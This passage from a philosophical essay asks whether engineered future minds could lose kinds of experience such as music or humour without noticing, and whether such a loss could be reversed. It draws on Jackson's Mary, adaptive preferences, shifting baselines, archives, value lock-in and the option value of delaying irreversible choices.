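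If only good variety counts, there is no reason to create bad experiences on purpose, but they could still arise by accident. Engineers who explore unfamiliar kinds of mind may not know whether a mind will suffer until they run it. A society could reduce this risk by exploring slowly and staying close to minds it understands, though it would lose some variety. It could also tolerate mild sadness while ruling out torment. This is consistent with Vinding's argument in *Priorities for reducing suffering* that reducing intense suffering is more obviously urgent than abolishing all suffering, and less likely to invite objections.

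The rule also requires a line between good and bad experiences, and mixed ones are hard to place. MacAskill divides an insight during a headache into two experiences, which works because the headache has nothing to do with the insight. Dividing a bittersweet memory in the same way counts the sweetness towards variety and the sadness as suffering, but leaves out the combination that people value.

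If the memory counts as one experience, it may matter a lot whether it is slightly good or slightly bad overall. On the measure Livermore favours, a rare sort of nostalgia worth +0.1 would add as much variety as a rare ecstasy, while the same nostalgia at −0.1 would add none. MacAskill's formula avoids this jump, because an experience barely above zero adds very little. But both theories depend on whether an experience is above or below zero, and for grief that may not be settled at the time. If Cholbi is right, whether a year of mourning was worth having can depend on what the mourner learns from it afterwards.

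## Whether a loss would be noticed and could be undone

A mourner can look back on a bad year and decide what it was worth, because they remember it. If a whole kind of experience disappeared, eventually nobody would remember having it, so nobody could judge it this way. People rarely repair a loss they haven't noticed, so whether simplification would be permanent depends partly on what the remaining minds could learn about what had been lost.

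### Mary, Fred and the country of the blind

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, the philosopher Frank Jackson (1982) describes a scientist called Mary who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. From a black-and-white television she learns every physical fact about colour vision, including how the wavelengths of light from the sky lead people to call it blue. Jackson thought it obvious that she would still learn something when she left the room and saw colours, and he concluded that the physical facts leave something out. The worry about unnoticed loss depends only on the weaker claim that Mary did not learn what red looks like from her studies.

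Jackson also describes Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups that look the same to everyone else. If someone shuffles the tomatoes while he is blindfolded, he later sorts them the same way again. To Fred, the two colours are as different as yellow and blue. Until Fred turned up, nobody else knew they were missing a colour, because missing a colour doesn't feel like anything. Jackson compares them to the blind community in H. G. Wells's story "The Country of the Blind", where a sighted man never manages to convince anyone that he can see. They accept that he avoids ditches and wins fights, but think his supposed sense is nothing more than that.

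The contented workers might think about music in the same way. They would know from historical records that their ancestors paid to sit in concert halls and sometimes wept there. They could reasonably infer that music had helped people relax or make friends, and point out that they themselves relax and cooperate well without it.

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people what something is like, which they could not have known beforehand, and also changes what they care about. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives her example of tasting durian, a fruit. Someone who has only heard that it smells of dead rats can't know how it tastes or how much they would value the taste. Trying it teaches people something new but probably doesn't change what they care about. Gaining a sense of humour might do both for one of the workers. She could not know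 in advance what finding a joke funny would be like, and afterwards she might no longer care about her work. If she turned down the offer, we would learn little from her refusal about whether humour was worth having.

Some philosophers think people can know more in advance than Paul allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports several replies about becoming a parent, Paul's main example. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Amy Kind thinks the difficulty is a matter of degree, so a person with a good enough imagination could work up from babysitting to imagining parenthood. In a simpler case, someone who has eaten green and red grapes can sensibly guess what a yellow one tastes like.

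These replies work best when the missing experience resembles a familiar one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they are weakest for people who gain or lose a whole sense. Minds that had lost one shade of blue could perhaps imagine it from the neighbouring shades, but minds that had lost hearing or humour would have nothing similar to start from. The losses that matter most would therefore be the hardest to imagine. They would also leave the most obvious evidence, since a worker who read old novels would keep finding passages she could not understand. She could easily discover that something was missing without knowing whether the loss mattered.

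The worker might rely on statistics instead. Suppose 95% of her ancestors said that music was one of the best things in their lives. The philosopher Sarah Moss points out that you can infer your own chances from such a figure only if you can rule out belonging to a group with a different figure. For instance, half of all mothers might call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline pain relief might say so. The worker has good reason to suspect that she differs from her ancestors, because engineers designed her to.

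### Why "I don't miss it" is weak evidence

Asking the workers whether they have lost anything may not reveal a loss, because people tend to adjust what they want to what they can get. In *Sour Grapes* (2016), first published in 1983, the philosopher Jon Elster calls the results adaptive preferences. The title refers to the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, keeping the grapes from the fox does it no harm. Elster objects that the fox thinks they are sour only because it could not have them.

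LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, in Elster's account, people adjust their preferences unconsciously, which relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. The workers do not quite fit this description because they never wanted music and so had no discomfort to relieve. Their ancestors may have adapted, but engineers gave the present workers their preferences.

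This makes their answers even less informative. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill suggests that people in a future dictatorship would probably endorse their leader because somebody would have designed them to. Their approval would not show that the leader was good. Similarly, suppose you think losing music was equally likely to have been harmless or bad for the workers. You expect 99% of workers to say they don't miss it if the loss was harmless, and 97% if it was bad. Hearing one worker say so should raise your confidence that the loss was harmless from 50% to only about 50.5%.

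But treating people's reports about their own lives as mere adaptation has a bad history. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, discusses disabled people who say they are happy and are told they have simply got used to their situation. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that the same reasoning could explain away the happiness of gay people or women, which would be absurd. Her objection suggests that a preference is not mistaken merely because it could be adaptive.

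Marsh himself answers by separating two kinds of claim. He imagines a deaf woman, Anita, who says that she is happy and values being deaf. Her experience is excellent evidence for this, far better than a stranger's guess. But if she has never been able to hear and says she would have been no happier as a hearing person, her experience alone gives less support, because it doesn't include a life with hearing. Marsh has the same doubt about a hearing person's claim that they would have been less happy if born deaf, and about his own belief that he would have enjoyed life less as a lawyer in Australia.

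By this distinction, we should believe the workers when they say they are happy, but they are guessing when they say music would not make them better off. People who love music and feel sure that it would are guessing too. Barnes's objection also has less force here, because the workers' society has nobody to compare them with. Deaf people live alongside hearing people, some of them used to hear, and researchers can compare the well-being of large groups of each.

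Restoring musical experience in a few volunteers would provide better evidence. If nearly all of them chose to keep it, that would be some evidence of its value, though it would still depend on judges like Mill's, who may prefer whatever they have at the time. The workers would also need a reason to run the experiment, and being content does not give them one.

### How each generation sets its own standard

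People might also fail to notice a loss because it happens slowly. Ecologists use the term "shifting baseline syndrome" for the tendency of each generation to treat the environment it grew up with as normal. A young fisherman who has never seen a large catch may think today's small catches are healthy.

*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries that compared how people of different ages saw their environment. In 55 of the 64 measures with a clear direction, older people had the higher standard or reported more change. Among Italian fishers, the youngest generation thought fewer seabed species had declined than the oldest did, a difference of more than 80%.

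The evidence has weaknesses, most of which Soga and Gaston acknowledge. They counted only the direction of each result, not its size or statistical significance. About 80% of the measures came from people such as farmers and fishers. Journals may have been less willing to publish studies that found no difference. Many studies asked how much the environment had changed, and older people have had longer to see it change.

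Suppose each generation loses 1% of the kinds of experience its parents had. No generation sees much decline, but after a hundred generations only about 37% of the original kinds remain. Parfit's series from Mozart to muzak has the same structure, except that the generations in this example don't know about the earlier steps.

A biologist can correct a shifted baseline by looking up old catch records, because a count of cod means the same to every generation. Records would help less with lost experience, since the number of jokes in an old play means much less to someone who has never found anything funny. On the other hand, uploads, unlike fishers, need not die. An upload that was ten thousand years old might remember what music was like at the start and object to each further loss. This would protect against gradual loss only if such minds kept both their memories and their ability to appreciate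 music, and they might well edit out memories that distressed them.

### Five degrees of loss

"Losing music" could describe anything from a quiet year to an irreversible change in the universe. The table distinguishes five conditions.

| Condition | What it would mean for music | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the experience now | Everyone can enjoy music, but nobody is listening | Somebody plays a record |
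| Nobody has the capacity | No existing mind can hear music as music | Engineers rebuild the capacity from stored minds, brain scans or genes |
| No record remains | Nobody has a description or copy good enough to rebuild from | Evolution or experiment happens to produce the capacity again |
| Nobody wants it back | The archive exists, but nobody opens it | Someone's values change, or someone with other values arrives |
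| Others have committed the resources | People want music back but control no matter or energy to make it with | Those in control trade, give up or lose what they hold |

The conditions are partly independent. A society might have perfect archives but no wish to use them, as is probably true of the contented workers. Or a few people might long to restore a lost sense but have no record of it. The last condition can also be met to different degrees, since a single computer might be enough to bring music back for one listener but not for a trillion.

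A loss is easy to reverse only if the capacity survives or can be rebuilt, and someone wants it and has the means to recover it. Because all these conditions must hold, their chances multiply. If there is an 80% chance that a usable record survives, a 10% chance that anyone wants to use it, and a 50% chance that they have the resources, the chance of recovery is 4%. Guaranteeing that a usable record survives would raise this only to 5%, while doubling the chance that someone wants it would raise it to 8%.

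### What an archive could keep

An archive could contain recordings and books, scientific descriptions of brains, or complete copies of minds that could run again. Recordings alone would not help the workers. Mary's scientific description did not tell her what red looked like, but engineers can use a description of a brain without understanding the experience that brain produces. Jackson imagines that scientists study Fred and find out how to give everyone else the same kind of visual system. People would then say that they finally knew what the extra colour was like. Even if the workers could never learn what music was like by reading, a detailed enough account of a musical brain might allow engineers to build them one.

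A complete enough physical record should make it possible to recreate a lost experience, and this doesn't depend much on whether Jackson's argument against physicalism succeeds. In 1982 he thought that events in the brain cause qualia, though qualia have no effect on the physical world. On that view, rebuilding the right brain should bring the experience back. Jackson later gave up the argument in *Postscript on Qualia*, and now thinks one could in principle deduce the redness of red from enough physical information about our world.

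It is hard to know what would make a scan "complete enough". It might record how neurons connect but leave out some chemical detail that matters for emotion. If consciousness depends on the physical material, as some theories discussed earlier suggest, a copy running on a computer might laugh at jokes without finding them funny. Nobody in the workers' society could check by comparing the copy with an original. The copy would probably say that jokes were as funny as ever whether or not it still found them funny.

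Some kinds of experience also need more than one brain. Dry humour depends on a shared language and on someone who knows when you are joking, and homesickness requires a home. A restored human who woke up alone among the workers could remember laughing with friends, but might never laugh that way again. An archive meant to keep these experiences possible would have to include families or whole communities, and someone would have to decide whether it was right to wake them in a world they had not chosen. It would also need a broad sample, because an archive of only the thousand most productive people of its time could be technically perfect and still leave out most of what other people had felt.

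Physical decay is probably a smaller problem. Suppose a storage site has a 1% chance of being lost each century. A single site would have about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years. With ten independent sites, each restored from the others if lost, the chance of losing all ten in a given century would be one in a hundred billion billion. But the sites would not be independent if one government controlled them all, because a single decision to free up the space could erase every copy.

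### When nobody wants it back

MacAskill's work on lock-in is mostly about why such decisions might last. He thinks some of the most important cases of lock-in are those in which powerful people could change their society but never choose to. The term ordinarily suggests a state that nobody can leave, which would exclude these cases, so he prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under their definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at some time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards. Lock-in has no sharp boundary with weaker forms of path-dependence, in which early events shape later ones.

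Several of the mechanisms that Forethought describes would keep people from opening an archive. Values have usually changed partly because older people die and younger people disagree with them. If parents or governments could choose the next generation's values, this source of change might disappear. People could also edit their own desires in ways they would then not want to reverse. MacAskill's example is a person who chooses to want to obey a religious teacher and to want to keep wanting this. A worker could likewise make herself want only to be absorbed in her work, and want to stay that way. She would then have a reason to refuse humour, since it might distract her, and to refuse any edit that would make her curious about it.

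Institutions could do the same with less need for agreement. MacAskill imagines a dominant power that wants its constitution to last forever. It builds an artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly human abilities in all areas, whose goal is to enforce the constitution, and gives it control of the police and the army. It stores copies of the machine in many places and periodically reloads the original to check that later versions still have the same goal. So even if this technology allowed an archive to preserve human experience, it could also preserve a rule against opening the archive.

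Resources could become committed without any such rule. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first may keep them indefinitely. A group could then fill its galaxies with hedonium without having to persuade anyone else.

Leaders would not need to plan a permanent lock-in from the start. MacAskill suggests that leaders who are secure for ten years could use that time to become secure for another twenty, then another forty, and so on, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Twenty rounds would last about ten million years. But the risk of failure in each round would have to keep falling. If it stayed at 5%, the leaders would have only a 36% chance of getting through all twenty.

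Lock-in could protect variety or make its loss permanent, depending on who has power when it happens. A constitution could require every government to maintain the archives, or it could reserve a thousand star systems for people who live in different ways. If star systems were easy to defend, even a small and eccentric group could keep its way of life for as long as its star lasted.

Permanent simplification might count as an existential risk in Bostrom's sense, even though nobody dies. He defines existential risks as threats to cause the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or to destroy permanently and drastically its potential for a desirable future. His classification has four classes:

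- *Human extinction.* Humanity dies out before it develops nearly all the technology it could.
- *Permanent stagnation.* Humanity survives but never reaches that level.
- *Flawed realisation.* Humanity reaches it, but in a way that is dismal and impossible to put right.
- *Subsequent ruination.* Humanity reaches it with good prospects and then ruins them.

If the workers' society fits any category, the category is flawed realisation. Putting it there requires showing both that its future is dismal compared with what was possible and that nobody can or will put it right. Someone who thinks hedonium is the best use of matter would accept the category but put a universe kept permanently varied in it instead.

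### Reasons to expect further change

Past arrangements have rarely lasted. Empires that seemed permanent have fallen, and their subjects' descendants often hold beliefs the emperors would have punished. Sceptics can reasonably point out that predictions of a permanent state of the world have a poor record. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson doubts that a single power could take over suddenly and hold its values fixed. He expects any power that did dominate Earth's civilisation to face competition from expanding alien civilisations in about a billion years.

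MacAskill answers the general point by comparing history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. Leaders have lost control because they died, made mistakes, faced rivals or failed to foresee new inventions, and technology could remove most of these causes. This explains how the future could differ from the past but does not show that it will. MacAskill isn't confident that it will. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the future's value (roughly, how widely the possible outcomes differ), which would leave most of the uncertainty in place.

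The historical argument also shows less than it seems to about lost experience, because a temporary arrangement can do lasting damage. MacAskill mentions the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. The end of the medieval popes' power did not bring the Cathars back. A regime that deleted every record of musical minds could likewise cause a permanent loss, even if it collapsed after a century.

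New kinds of experience might still appear. Evolution has produced new senses many times, and MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would eventually build a civilisation. He also thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens will eventually settle our part of the universe, even if all life on Earth ends. Both estimates are rough, and they concern civilisation rather than what its members would feel. Evolution could change little in the workers' society if engineers checked every copy for errors. Curiosity might change more if some of the workers' jobs required it and it sometimes led them to wonder about their ancestors. But new kinds of experience would not console somebody who values humour itself, because evolution is unlikely to produce the same thing twice.

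### The value of waiting

People have a reason to delay a choice that is hard to reverse if they may later learn whether it was a mistake. The economists Arrow and Fisher developed this idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. Because a developer can still build next year but cannot restore the wilderness after building, preserving the land has extra value, which economists call quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, but not a dislike of risk.

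Suppose the officials are deciding whether to convert a varied world into a monoculture, and they think there is a 10% chance (an invented figure) that variety matters.

| Choice | Value if variety does not matter (90%) | Value if variety matters (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert now | 100 | 60 | 96 |
| Keep variety for ever | 90 | 110 | 92 |
| Wait, learn the answer, then choose | 100 | 110 | 101, minus the cost of delay |

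If the officials had to make a final choice today, they should convert, because 96 is more than 92. But if they can wait and find out whether variety matters, they can choose the better option in either case, and the expected value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 110 = 101. Waiting is therefore the best choice if the delay reduces that value by less than 5, even though the officials are 90% sure that variety doesn't matter.

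Traeger (2014) distinguishes the value of learning while waiting from the net advantage of waiting over converting now, two quantities that people often confuse in such cases. If delay reduces the officials' payoff by 3, they get 98 by waiting and learning, but only 93 if they wait, learn nothing and then convert. Learning is worth 5 to them once they have decided to wait. Converting now would give them 96, so the net advantage of waiting is only 2.

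The argument for waiting depends heavily on the conversion being irreversible. Suppose the officials could turn the monoculture back into a varied world at a loss of 10 units of value. They could then convert now and reverse it only if variety turned out to matter, for an expected loss of 1 unit. Waiting would be better only if the delay lost less than that. If reversal involved no loss, there would be little reason to wait.

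The case for waiting would vanish only if the officials could still learn the answer after converting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. This assumption is natural for many facts about a forest, but much less so for a monoculture, whose inhabitants may have no interest in the question and no other way of living to compare with their own. If conversion ended the inquiry, even a cheap method of reversal would go unused, and the case for waiting would be as strong as before.

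### How far the argument goes

While the officials wait, stars burn fuel that nobody uses, and people live less happily than they could. If each century of waiting reduced the value by 0.5 in the example, waiting would be worthwhile only if the answer came within ten centuries. The officials might also lose control to less patient rivals while they waited, unless they had something like Bostrom's singleton to prevent it.

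The officials may also never learn the answer. Philosophers have disagreed about quality and quantity of pleasure since at least Mill's time, and no experiment could settle whether a world can be better without being better for anyone. If the officials have only a 20% chance of learning the answer, and would convert after waiting if they didn't learn it, waiting is worth 97 minus the loss from delay. The largest such loss they should accept falls from 5 to 1. If they were certain to get an answer but it had a 10% chance of being wrong, waiting would also be worth less, at 99.6 before subtracting the loss from delay.

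The people doing the learning might also change. If the officials' descendants gradually lost their sense of humour while they debated, that loss of variety could lead them to agree that variety didn't matter. Waiting would be useful only if it preserved a range of minds able to judge the question, as well as the physical resources.

The figures in the table depend on the assumption that one scale can measure both outcomes. The value of 60 if variety matters and the value of 100 if it doesn't come from two different moral theories, and it is unclear what would make a point on one equal to a point on the other. If the loss for people who value variety were five times as large, converting now would be worth only 76, and waiting would be the best choice for almost any penalty for delay below 9. Someone who distrusts such comparisons can still accept the general reason for caution without relying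 on the figures.

The argument for waiting supports delaying only steps that are hard to reverse. It gives no reason against adding a new sense or letting some people try a simpler life, particularly since these experiments might help answer the question. A society that refused to change, keeping exactly today's kinds of experience, would forgo all the unexplored ones, and if it did so permanently, it would lock itself in too.

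MacAskill makes a similar distinction in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), where he recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. He quotes Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. He also mentions the interim agreements that began Intelsat, the international satellite project. Talks on a definitive version started after five years, and it came into force four years later. MacAskill's proposals are mainly about the government of advanced AI and the ownership of space, but a temporary ban on converting galaxies could work the same way. People would still have to want to renew the ban each time, and the workers' ancestors would have had slightly fewer kinds of experience at each vote than at the one before.
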